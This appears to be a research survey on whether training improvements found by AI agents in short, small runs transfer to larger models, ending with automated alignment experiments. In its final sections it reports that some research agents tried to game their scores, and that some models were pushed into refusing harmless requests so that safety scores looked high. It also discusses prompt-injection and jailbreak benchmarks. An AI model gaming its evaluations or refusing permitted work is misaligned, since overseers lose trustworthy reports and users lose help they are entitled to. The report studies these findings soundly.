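where $\ell_i$ is the loss with the change and $\ell_0$ the loss without it. Repeated runs of the unchanged model gave a noise floor, below which a gap could be due to chance. The simplest prediction assumed that the full-scale gap would equal the small-scale one. A more complex method used learning curves from earlier experiments to estimate where each small run would end up.

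On the smaller of two production models, the proxies saved 88% of the compute. Six of the 14 test changes had full-scale effects above the noise floor, and the proxies put all six in the right order, which random guessing would do once in 720 tries. Across all 14 changes, the rank correlation was 0.76 with the simple method and 0.80 with the complex one.

The larger model needs about 35 times as much computation per prediction. Its proxies saved 79%, but the simple method's average error on the two click-prediction tasks was about twice the noise floor. The complex method brought the error below that floor and had a rank correlation of 0.71 over seven changes.

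The smaller model's perfect ordering of the six changes is less useful than it sounds, because the researchers identified those six by their full-scale effects, which someone with only the small runs would not know. The samples are also small.

Wesanekar and colleagues say their method should work when training gives stable results, a simple and consistent rule connects gaps on the small model to gaps at full scale, and a gap rarely changes sign between the two. They check the last condition on earlier changes whose full-scale effects Meta already knows. Fewer than 10% of the signs reversed on the smaller model, mostly where the effect was too small to matter. They advise rejecting any way of shrinking a model that reverses more than 15–20% of the signs.

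Most users of autoresearch have no such archive of full-scale results. Their search runs are also much smaller relative to full-scale training. Meta's proxies used 12% and 21% of the full compute, while a five-minute search run uses about 0.5% of the GPU time of a GPT-2-level run in nanochat.

### Designs whose advantage depends on scale

Some designs help large models much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the *compute-equivalent gain*. If a new design needs only $C/f(C)$ of compute to match what an old one achieves with $C$, its gain is $f(C)$. A gain of 2 means the new design needs half as much compute.

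Suppose that the reducible part of the loss is $aC^{-\alpha}$ for the old design and $bC^{-\beta}$ for the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}.$$

If the exponents are the same, the gain is constant and a small experiment measures it correctly. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the gain grows with compute. For example, suppose $1-\alpha/\beta$ is 0.2 and the new design has a gain of 0.5 in a search run, so it needs twice as much compute as the old one. A keep-or-discard loop would reject it. But the two designs are equal at 32 times the compute, and the new design has a gain of 1.4 at 192 times, which is the ratio between a GPT-2-level run and an autoresearch search run.

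Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, which processes text one token at a time. The Transformer's gain was 7.9 at a fairly high loss and 29 at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77.

The gains from most other improvements, by contrast, varied little with scale. When the researchers removed several later refinements from a modern Transformer, including its activation function, normalisation and way of encoding word positions, it needed more compute by about the same factor at every size they tested. Most of the individual improvements were worth less than a factor of two. Together, the tested changes and the move from the LSTM gave a 7.9-fold gain at small scale, although multiplying their separate gains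 would predict a 21.7-fold gain. A researcher who multiplies the gains in an agent's log could overestimate the total in the same way.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms became 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, measured at the largest budgets. Two changes whose benefits depend on scale account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale: the Transformer and the move to Chinchilla scaling, which increases model size and data in equal proportion. The earlier rule, from OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws, called for too little data for large models. Later researchers traced this error partly to the study's small models and partly to its fixed-length warmup, so small experiments had misled the developers of much larger models.

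These totals are uncertain because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated far beyond that size. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have scaled better. Still, the evidence suggests that small runs can give a fair measure of many routine refinements but may understate the benefit of a rare, important design change.

A design that helps large models can also show no benefit in small ones. *Architectural Trade-offs in Small Language Models Under Compute Constraints* (2025) found that rotary position encoding, a standard component of large language models, did not lower the test loss of very small ones. An agent testing only models of that size would have had no reason to keep it.

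### Making small models fail like large ones

Large models sometimes become unstable when trained with settings that work well for small models. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced two of these instabilities in small models by raising the learning rate.

One failure begins in the attention layers, which compute a score for each pair of tokens and turn the scores into weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. If the scores become very large, almost all the weight falls on a single token and training can break down. The remedy used in large models, *qk-layernorm*, rescales the numbers that go into the scores. It worked equally well in small models at high learning rates.

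The researchers then used smaller models to predict a failure in a larger one. They recorded the highest attention score at each model size and learning rate, and noticed that training had failed in every run where this score exceeded 10,000. A curve through the data predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would cross this limit at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained the model, and training failed as predicted.

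An ordinary search run would probably miss the value of qk-layernorm, because a small model trains well without it at moderate learning rates and the extra computation uses up part of a fixed time budget. A researcher has to test the small model over a wide range of learning rates to see the benefit. Wortsman and colleagues summarise such a test as *learning-rate sensitivity*, the average amount by which the final loss exceeds the best loss across rates from 0.0003 to 0.3.

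Some problems have little effect until a model is large. AdamW divides each update by a measure of recent gradient size plus a tiny constant, usually $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. Gradients shrink as models grow, and in the 4.8-billion-parameter model at a high learning rate they became about as small as the constant, shrinking the updates too much. Lowering the constant to $10^{-15}$ improved the loss. In a small model with much larger gradients, the same edit would change almost nothing, so a loop would have no basis for keeping it.

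Wortsman and colleagues also found a small reversal when they changed how attention scores are scaled. Standard attention divides the scores by the square root of the number of dimensions in each attention head, while the full version of μP divides by the number itself. The μP scaling slightly lowered the loss of their smallest model but raised the loss of their largest.

### Why small runs cannot validate themselves

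In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026), König, Pawelczyk and colleagues view a change to a training program as an experimental treatment. A proxy experiment measures the treatment's average effect on a small training recipe, but the developer wants to know its effect on the target recipe.

With enough runs, small experiments are good at showing that an effect is larger than the noise, which König and colleagues call *statistical validity*. They are also good at showing that a change caused the effect (*internal validity*), because the researcher changes one thing and controls the rest. The main threat is to *external validity*, which is whether the result also holds for the target recipe.

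Further small runs cannot remove that threat, because two changes can have identical effects at every size and length that a researcher tests and different effects beyond that range. Fitting a scaling law does not avoid the problem, because a researcher who extrapolates from the law assumes that the trend will continue. König and colleagues conclude that researchers have to check the prediction with larger runs.

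Small models have sometimes predicted the results of larger ones well. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute, and Wortsman and colleagues predicted a failure before it happened. König and colleagues accept that a field can learn from experience which extrapolations to trust, and that theory can support them. But that experience comes from larger runs and covers only particular outcomes and kinds of change. For example, scaling laws predict pretraining loss well, but several studies found that they fail when the mix of training data changes. Small models also can't be used to measure an ability that appears only in large ones.

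This limits how much an agent can rely on the record of earlier proxies. Successful predictions about learning rates give little reason to trust a five-minute test of a new attention mechanism, and an agent that is allowed to rewrite the whole training program can propose changes that have no such record.

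## Tests of agent-found changes in longer and larger runs

When a change has no record from earlier proxies, a researcher has to run it at a larger scale to find out whether it transfers. In 2026, a few people did this with changes that agents had found in short runs. Some trained for longer, some used a larger model, and some did both.

Let $g(N,T)$ be the true gain from a change in a model of size $N$ trained for a time $T$. The search uses a small model $n$ and a short time $t$. Then

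$$g(N,T)-g(n,t)=\underbrace{g(n,T)-g(n,t)}_{\text{longer training}}+\underbrace{g(N,T)-g(n,T)}_{\text{larger model}}.$$

Comparing only the search run with the target run shows the combined effect of longer training and a larger model on the gain from a change. Separating the two effects also requires training the small model for the full time, with and without the change.

### Karpathy's changes on a 24-layer model

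Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes on a 12-layer nanochat model and kept about 20, which Karpathy then applied to a 24-layer model. The project measures how long eight H100 GPUs take to train a model that beats GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 language tests. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the agent's changes cut this time from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

Noise probably doesn't explain the improvement. Karpathy ran the previous version seven times and got CORE scores from 0.251 to 0.268, with an average of 0.257. Five runs with the agent's changes averaged 0.269, higher than the best of those seven. The agent chose the changes by their results on the 12-layer model, so lucky scores there cannot have inflated the 24-layer result.

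Karpathy could have stopped training even earlier if CORE had been the only goal, but he also wanted validation loss to be no worse than before. It was 0.7181 BPB with the changes and 0.7185 without them, so the changes cut the time needed to reach the same validation loss by roughly 11%. The new runs used 8.7 training tokens per parameter instead of 9.5. If the number of parameters stayed the same, this accounts for about three quarters of the time saved, and faster steps account for the rest.

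The leaderboard entry does not give the length of the search runs. The agent was a private version of autoresearch, so the public version's limit of five minutes on one GPU may not have applied. Garry's List reports that the private version ran on eight H100s. The *nanochat* instructions estimate that a 12-layer training run takes about five minutes, using a command that runs on eight GPUs. The pace of the search is consistent with this estimate. Seven hundred experiments in two days is about one every four minutes, and Bansal (2026), in *Karpathy’s Autoresearch*, reports 110 changes in 12 hours, or about one every six and a half minutes.

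Five minutes on eight GPUs is 40 GPU-minutes, eight times as much as a public autoresearch run gets. The 24-layer run then used only about 22 times the GPU time of a search run, compared with a factor of 192 between a public search run and a two-hour nanochat run.

The project's code also makes transfer easier. A user of *nanochat* sets the number of layers, and the code calculates the width, learning rates, weight decay and amount of training text. If the private version kept these defaults, each search run was a complete training run for a small model, with about as many tokens per parameter as the target run.

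Karpathy had added some of these rules after a setting tuned on a small model did not transfer well to a larger one. The standard batch of about 500,000 tokens came from tuning a 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model did better with a million. About a month before the agent's changes set the new record, Karpathy wrote a rule that calculates the batch size from the depth. The program therefore already corrected for at least one difference between small and large models when the agent's changes were added.

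Many of the changes were also fairly ordinary, such as better averaging rates for AdamW, a better weight-decay schedule, and some regularisation that the embeddings had lacked. Gundlach and colleagues found that most routine refinements help by about the same factor at every size they tested, so changes like these should transfer to larger runs more often than a new kind of layer would.

According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), Karpathy said the changes were additive and transferred to 24 layers. But the leaderboard only has a result for the whole set, so a few of the 20 changes could be useless or harmful at 24 layers. The 24-layer model was also larger and trained for longer. To separate the effects of model size and training time, Karpathy would have to train the 12-layer model for longer, with and without the changes.

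In a comment on Hacker News, Karpathy reported that a second round of autoresearch cut the time again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65. This time the instructions told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a project in which people compete to train a small language model quickly. Some of the gains came from new architecture code rather than tuning. But people had already tested and selected ideas in that project, which may have helped the changes transfer.

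adlrocha's *Auto-research* reports that some improvements from one search session did not reappear in the next, and quotes Karpathy's comment that "these things are fragile". When a gain fails to reappear even without longer training or a larger model, the failure suggests noise or a dependence on the rest of the program.

### The targets and rankings in Auto-Research Arena

Chen and colleagues tested longer training without enlarging the model. Their benchmark, *Auto-Research Arena*, has nine targets. Four are the tokens, weight updates, time and operations per token that a program uses in training. The other five are:

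- the number of parameters;
- the peak memory during training;
- the memory that the finished model needs for each text it is processing;
- the time the finished model takes to generate text after a very short prompt;
- the time it takes after a long prompt.

The 1.05 BPB threshold applies to all nine and is slightly worse than the starting program's loss after ten minutes. Every candidate trains for up to ten minutes on one A100 with the same random seed, and each search gets 100 experiments.

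Chen and colleagues compared six search methods that use language models, first with Claude Opus 5 and then with GPT-6 Astra. Alongside the Opus 5 searches, they also tested TPE, a statistical method that tunes a fixed list of settings. They gave the methods Elo ratings, as in chess, by comparing their best results on each target. Ratings are comparable only within a column because each column's average is set to 1,500. The numbers in brackets are the average number of experiments per search.

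| Method | How it searches | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoScientists | A team of agents | 1,729 (85) | 1,299 (30) |
| Sequential Search | One program, one proposal at a time | 1,688 (88) | 1,702 (100) |
| Arbor | A tree of hypotheses | 1,632 (54) | 1,460 (15) |
| GEAR | An evolving population | 1,622 (100) | 1,835 (100) |
| Beam Search | Up to four programs at once | 1,439 (97) | 1,423 (96) |
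| Heuresis | An archive of varied programs | 1,350 (100) | 1,281 (87) |
| TPE | A fixed list of settings | 1,039 (100) | – |

AutoScientists fell from first place with Opus 5 to fifth with GPT-6 Astra, but it ran far fewer experiments with the second model. The ratings therefore reflect how many experiments each combination of method and model ran, as well as how good its ideas were. They also measure only the best result, not how many experiments a method needed to find it. On the training-time target with Opus 5, four methods reached 270 seconds, but GEAR needed 12 experiments and Heuresis needed 99.

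None of these ratings measures transfer. A method can rank highly because it is good at finding changes that suit ten-minute runs.

### Six programs retrained for an hour

Chen and colleagues then took two programs from each of the searches for fewer tokens, fewer updates and less time. They retrained all six from scratch for 60 minutes and compared them with the starting program, which they call the reference. The table gives each program's saving at 30 minutes, which is how much less of the target resource (tokens, updates or time) it had used than the reference needed to reach the same loss.

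| Target | Method | Saving at 30 minutes | Led until about | BPB at 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Reference | – | – | 0.9295 |
| Time | Sequential Search | 28.5% | 44 minutes | 0.9662 |
| Time | AutoScientists | 34.5% | 46 minutes | 0.9647 |
| Tokens | GEAR | 43.3% | 51 minutes | 0.9478 |
| Tokens | Sequential Search | 34.4% | 42 minutes | 0.9765 |
| Updates | AutoScientists | 30.1% | – | 0.9409 |
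| Updates | Sequential Search | 39.6% | – | 0.9365 |

All six were well ahead of the reference after half an hour, but by the end of the hour they were behind it by 0.007 to 0.047 BPB.

Chen and colleagues blame learning-rate schedules that ended before the longer runs did. The AutoScientists program selected for time reached a learning rate of zero after about 24 minutes, and its loss was the same at 60 minutes as at 30. The GEAR program's learning rate fell to 2% of its peak after about 27 minutes. The program continued to improve, from 0.9593 to 0.9478 BPB, but the reference improved much faster.

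The timing may explain why the agents chose such schedules. With Opus 5, the best AutoScientists program in the time search reached the required loss after 240 seconds, or 40% of a ten-minute run, and 24 minutes is the same share of an hour. If this is the program that Chen and colleagues retrained, its schedule stretched with the time limit, but it was designed to finish when the loss fell below 1.05, because nothing later in the run counted towards the target.

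This makes the test an unusual case of short-run bias. An autoresearch agent tries to get the lowest loss at the end of five minutes, so it has a reason to keep the program learning until then. Agents in these three searches only had to get below a fixed loss with as little compute as possible, so their programs could sacrifice later progress well before the ten-minute search run ended.

The savings of 28.5% to 43.3% in the 30-minute comparison are probably too favourable to the agents' programs, just as the 60-minute results are probably too harsh. If the reference kept Karpathy's default schedule, its learning rate was still high at 30 minutes, while the rates of at least two of the agents' programs had already fallen to their minimum. Finished runs were then being compared with an unfinished one. The reference's loss fell by 0.035 BPB in the last 14 minutes, which fits this explanation.

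A fairer test would change only the schedules, so that every program's learning rate fell until minute 60. If the six programs then beat the reference, the reversal happened because their original schedules ran out. If they still lost, something else in the programs must suit only short runs. That could be model size, because the rules capped the number of parameters but let agents reduce it. In Chavarro Polania's longer runs, a larger model overtook smaller ones that had scored better at ten minutes.

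The two programs selected for few updates came closest to the reference at 60 minutes. They may use large batches, which suit long runs better. But with only two programs per target, the result could also be due to chance.

### A new search with one-hour runs

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave an agent a library of ideas from the earlier searches, which it could combine, change or ignore, and asked it for the lowest loss after up to an hour of training. Its best program reached 0.9112 BPB, compared with 0.9295 for the reference, with the same number of parameters. With the same number of arithmetic operations, training loss fell from 2.617 to 2.544.

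None of the 56 valid programs in the first round beat the reference, but 44 of 56 did in the second, and all 25 did in the sixth. Across the six rounds, 203 of 305 valid programs beat it, so one lucky run cannot explain the improvement. Which program is best remains uncertain, because the top two differed by only 0.000008 BPB and each ran once.

The agent reached the winning design through several changes. It first shared one embedding table between layers and redistributed the width of the feedforward layers, which process each token separately. This lowered the loss to 0.9192 BPB. It then changed the width distribution again and moved some embeddings to different layers, which lowered the loss to 0.9122. In the final design, each block has two half-width feedforward layers instead of one full-width layer. Applying the same feedforward layer twice, an apparently similar idea, scored 0.9349,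 worse than the reference.

The contrast with the six retrained programs is encouraging for ideas from short runs, but the agent's ability to adapt those ideas was not the only difference between the two experiments. The new search selected programs by their loss after up to an hour, so it could reject any idea that helped only early in training. It also used much more computing time, up to 305 GPU-hours for its 305 programs, compared with about 17 for 100 ten-minute runs.

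A control search without the idea library would show how much the earlier discoveries contributed. An agent that started from the reference might have found an equally good program in the same number of one-hour runs. Chen and colleagues traced ten ideas in the winner's history back to the short searches, but this does not show how much those ideas lowered the loss. They compared the new program with the reference only in one-hour runs, the length used in the search, so its performance in longer runs or larger models is unknown.

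### Longer runs or more runs

With a fixed amount of computing time, a loop can test many programs briefly or a few for longer. Chen and colleagues tried four ways of dividing 20 GPU-hours. In each, they used Beam Search to look for the smallest model with a loss below 2.0 BPB, a very loose requirement.

| Time per run | Programs tested | Parameters in smallest model | BPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 60 | 123,272 | 1.986 |
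| 40 minutes | 30 | 3.2 million | 1.202 |
| 80 minutes | 15 | 11.5 million | 1.061 |
| 100 minutes | 12 | 7.9 million | 1.152 |

The shortest runs found by far the smallest model, but progress toward the target depended mostly on how many times the search could shrink the program, so this does not show that short runs are generally better. Beam Search tests eight programs per generation once it holds four, so with 12 programs in total it had hardly begun to build on its own results. The longer searches also ended with much lower losses than the task required, so they still had room to remove parameters.

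Chen and colleagues do not claim to have found the best division. To test for short-run bias, they would have to use a target that matters in long training, such as the lowest loss, and train the four winners for the same long time. The experiment also kept the shared limit at 20 GPU-hours. With a larger budget, the search with 100-minute runs could have gone through more generations.

### Specialist agents

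*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* describes a larger team of agents. Each specialises in one part of the training program, such as the optimizer or the data, and reads a shared record of what the others have tried. The agents submitted 1,197 experiments on three tasks without human help during the search.

| Task | Experiments | Start | Best |
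|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf, validation BPB | 900 | 1.0810 | 1.0722 |
| 12-layer nanochat, CORE | 200 | 0.1618 | 0.2244 |
| CIFAR-10, seconds to reach 96% accuracy | 97 | 26.36 | 25.15 |

These results all come from the search setting, so they do not show how the changes behave in longer training or larger models. Transfer hardly matters for two of the tasks, because the search run is also the target run. The Parameter Golf competition limits training to ten minutes on eight H100s and file size to 16 MB, and the goal of the CIFAR-10 task is to train to a fixed accuracy quickly. A change that helps in these runs is a success even if it would fail over several hours.

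The nanochat result matters more for transfer, because people use the 12-layer model to find improvements for larger ones. CORE rose by 0.063, almost four times the range Karpathy saw in seven identical runs of a larger model, so the gain is unlikely to be noise. Part of it came from the repaired attention code, which wouldn't help on a machine where the original code already runs attention quickly. A transfer test would therefore first compare the old and new programs on the same amount of text, then repeat the comparison with 24 layers.

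The researchers also ran controlled comparisons on Parameter Golf. After 200 experiments, the specialist team had lowered the loss by 0.73%, ten agents without special roles by 0.60%, and a single agent by 0.52%. Agents that could not read the record of earlier experiments lowered it by 0.33%. This suggests that earlier results helped the agents choose better experiments, but the record contains only results from the same ten-minute setting. If a change misleads the first agent because it does better early in training, the other agents will read the same misleading result in the record.

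The company Prime Intellect ran an even larger set of searches, 153 in total by 18 models, in a contest to find faster optimizers for a small language model. Some searches lasted eight days, but agents can still judge every change by a short training run in a search that long. The company says it lacks "strong conviction" that methods found in such a contest will scale, and presents the contest mainly as a test of the agents' research ability.

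### Agents trained to predict what larger runs need

The agents in these studies look for changes that work at one scale, and people then test whether the changes transfer. *AutoLLMResearch* (Guo, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) instead trained an agent to use results from low-compute experiments to choose settings for high-compute ones. If the best settings move in a predictable direction as compute increases, the agent can learn to adjust for this.

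The researchers assembled a table of finished experiments, most of them from other groups, that represents over a million GPU-hours. The agent, a small language model with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, proposes a setting, looks up its result in the table, and tries again. It was trained first on examples of successful searches and then by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for proposing good settings in every attempt. In the tests, it had one to five attempts.

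| Settings to choose | Cheap experiments | Expensive experiments | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer sizes and number of layers | Medium GPT-2-style model | Large GPT-2-style model | Model size |
| Learning rate and batch size | 60–537 million parameters, 2–8 billion tokens | 215–537 million parameters, 20–100 billion tokens | Training length |
| Reinforcement-learning settings | 3 billion parameters, 256 examples | 3 billion parameters, 768 or 1,536 examples | Amount and type of data |
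| Mix of fine-tuning data | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Model size |

The second task separates the effects of longer training and larger models unusually well. It includes models with 268, 429 and 537 million parameters trained on both 2 billion and 20 billion tokens, so at each size only the training length differs. The first and fourth tasks change the model size but do not test longer training separately. The third uses different datasets as well as more examples, so its results cannot show the effect of length alone.

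Guo and colleagues measured regret on a scale where 0 is the best known result and 1 the worst. Average regret across the tasks was 0.247 for the untrained 4-billion-parameter model and 0.035 after both stages of training. On the architecture task, the trained agent reached a regret of about 0.01 with two attempts, while every other method stayed above 0.2.

On the learning-rate task, the trained agent also beat a simple method that reused the best settings from the low-compute experiments. This is direct evidence that copying the best settings from short runs can be worse than adjusting them for longer training, but it covers only two settings, which the agent chose from a fixed grid.

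In one example, the agent made a good choice for poor reasons. In two of the low-compute experiments, the best learning rate was 0.00195 with 268 million parameters and 0.00069 with 429 million. The agent inferred that larger models need lower rates and that longer training allows slightly higher ones. For 537 million parameters and 20 billion tokens, it chose 0.00195. The result was 0.67% better than with the much higher rate that the untrained agent chose.

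The starting point should have been below 0.00069 under the agent's own rule about model size, because the new model was larger than both earlier ones. The agent's rule about training length also conflicts with evidence that the best rate falls in longer runs at a fixed batch size, though choosing the batch size at the same time may explain part of this. The low regret on unseen experiments is therefore better evidence than the agent's written explanations that it learned something useful.

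Guo and colleagues also trained the agent on misleading experiments. For the reinforcement-learning task, they included only low-compute runs whose best setting was the worst one in the high-compute runs. The agent's choices became worse, but less so than those of NAP, an earlier method whose regret rose to about 0.43. The agent's choices improved quickly when the researchers added runs that were less misleading. With the full set, its regret was about 0.02, compared with 0.08 for NAP.

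The study does not test changes to the training code, and none of its tasks increases both model size and training length beyond the low-compute experiments. An agent that invents a new layer would have no table of earlier results to learn from. Even for ordinary settings, the agent needs low-compute experiments at several sizes or lengths to see which way the best values move. Public autoresearch holds the training time fixed, so a log from one machine contains no comparison between short and long runs.

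## Alignment experiments delegated to AI agents

Agents also run short training experiments in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In two studies Anthropic published in 2026, agents invented training methods, tested them on small models in runs of half an hour to two hours, and built on the ones that scored best. But an alignment method is useful only if it also works on much larger models and its effect survives later training.

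### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A weak model labels the training data, with some errors. The agents have to find a way to train a stronger model on these labels so that it does as well as it would with correct labels. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. The models' main task was to judge which of two chat answers people prefer.

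The score is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR). If $w$ is the weak model's accuracy, $c$ the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and $s$ its accuracy after training on the weak labels, then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s-w}{c-w}.$$

For example, if $w$ is 60% and $c$ is 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means an accuracy of 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague direction, and all of them could read one another's findings and code. Without separate directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress.

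The researchers chose small models partly to keep each fine-tuning run under two hours. They let the agents submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the agents picked their methods using the same questions that produced the 0.97 result. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect made the test set a validation set, and the winner's curse probably inflates the result. Tests on other data are better evidence of how well the methods work.

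### From chat answers to mathematics, code and Sonnet 4

Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested two of the agents' ideas on new datasets, on which the model judges whether a mathematical answer or a piece of code is correct. They retuned the settings but did not change the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best idea scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which is still twice the human-tuned result. The other idea scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code. It relied heavily on answers the strong model gave before any training, and those were much less accurate for code.

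The team also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of chat preferences. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this idea the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report, it had scored 0.78 in the search, not 0.97.

This method corrects the weak model's labels before training. It asks the untrained strong model which answer is better, using several prompts and both orders of the two answers, and combines its preference with an estimate of how reliable the weak label is. Suppose the weak model prefers answer B and is right four times out of five, whichever answer is better. If $m$ is the strength of the strong model's preference for A, in log-odds, the combined estimate is

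$$\ln\frac{P(B)}{P(A)} = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - m \approx 1.39 - m.$$

With a clear preference of $m = 2$, the probability of B falls from 80% to 35%, and the method changes the label to A. With a weak preference of $m = 0.2$, it falls only to 77%, and the label stays B. These numbers are invented to illustrate what Wen, Qiu and colleagues think went wrong, which is that the base model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels.

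The researchers suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge, because they asked for only a single letter, A or B, without letting it reason first. The trial is weak evidence about scale in any case, because the model, the data and the training system all changed at once. But it shows that a method can depend on a condition that happened to hold during the search, in this case a strong model with clear preferences.

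### Ten alignment failures in half-hour runs

In the second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had the agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. These included deception, *sycophancy* (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one H200 GPU.

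The researchers measured each failure on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so the agents had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. For example, a method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of three gaps scores 43%, but one that closes 80%, 80% and none scores zero.

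Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On deception, they averaged 85% over several runs, while proposals from six human researchers averaged 20%.

A further benchmark for each failure was hidden from the agents. The method that ranked first on the visible benchmarks beat the untrained model on all ten hidden ones. For the remaining tests, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported whichever of the leading methods for each failure did best on the hidden benchmark. Because they used that benchmark to choose the method, it is no longer an independent test of it.

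The independent test was Petri, a tool that uses AI models to invent situations meant to provoke bad behaviour and to judge the resulting conversations. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length.

The fixes also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, both on the hidden benchmarks and in Petri. This is direct evidence that fixes found in half-hour runs on small models can transfer to larger ones. The range of sizes is limited, though. The deception method, for example, was transferred only from a 2-billion-parameter model to one with about 9 billion. The tests also measured behaviour straight after the fix, with no further training.

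The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which 28 safety researchers made proposals, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, however, because the researchers had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also warn that the agents' score is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards.

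The fixes may also have reduced the models' general ability. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered scores in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions, but their samples were so small that a method could pass this check despite a drop of around ten points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten reported models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

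In both studies, some agents tried to game the score, and the researchers excluded the cases they detected.

### When the agents optimise one benchmark

The good results on hidden tests depended on using several benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner scored one team on only a single benchmark for *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions planted in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 11.9%.

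A repeat of the test used three teams working on jailbreaks, each scored on a different benchmark. Together the teams trained and scored 453 methods, and every team improved on its own benchmark. On the benchmarks a team had not seen, its winning method changed scores by an average of no more than 0.03 in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean safer behaviour. For two failures, the researchers ran Petri on methods from different parts of the ranking. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

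| Position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The lowest-ranked deception method had a positive benchmark score but made the model more deceptive in Petri. The winning methods were hardly safer than mid-ranked ones, and the small differences could be noise.

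*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a retitled version of the study, offers three possible explanations. Raising benchmark scores beyond a certain point may not make a model safer, the small models and half-hour runs may limit how safe a model can become, or safety may still be improving too slowly for the test to detect. A loop with longer runs could let the best methods pull ahead if the time limit is to blame, but would mainly raise benchmark scores if the benchmarks are to blame.

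### A week on 32B and 72B models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also ran two searches directly on larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Each search lasted seven days and used 12 agents, each with eight H100 GPUs. The agents tried to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once, which differed somewhat from those in the main study. Petri scored each model on 548 conversations.

The agents made 341 submissions in the 32B search, about one per agent every six hours. Eight GPUs provide about 47 GPU-hours in that time, compared with the half GPU-hour of training each method received in the main study. The searches could therefore have included much longer training runs, although the agents also spent time on planning and failed attempts.

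The score in the table below combines the share of behaviours that improved with the size of the improvements, and higher is better.

| | 32B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions scored | 340 | 227 |
| Submissions that passed all checks | 267 | 137 |
| Best score after one day | 17.13 | 20.19 |
| Best score after a week | 21.61 | 38.66 |
| Average Petri score, untrained model | 6.20 | 6.54 |
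| Average Petri score at the end | 4.92 | 4.30 |

Both searches stopped improving before the week was over. On the 72B model, the best submission came 80 hours before the end, and 112 more followed it.

Most rejected models had become too reluctant to answer harmless requests. One such 32B model scored 48.02, more than twice the winner's score, and beat the winner on nine of the ten behaviours. An agent can make a model look much safer by making it refuse more, so a safety score can mislead unless someone also checks that the model remains useful.

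These searches show that agents can make progress on larger models, but they do not test transfer, because the reported results come from the same models the agents searched on. Petri also guided the searches, so it could not serve as the independent test it was in the main study.

The same limit applies to a trial on one of Anthropic's models. Over about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had already received some alignment training. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the released Opus 4.8, closed 72%.

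### What small models and short runs leave out

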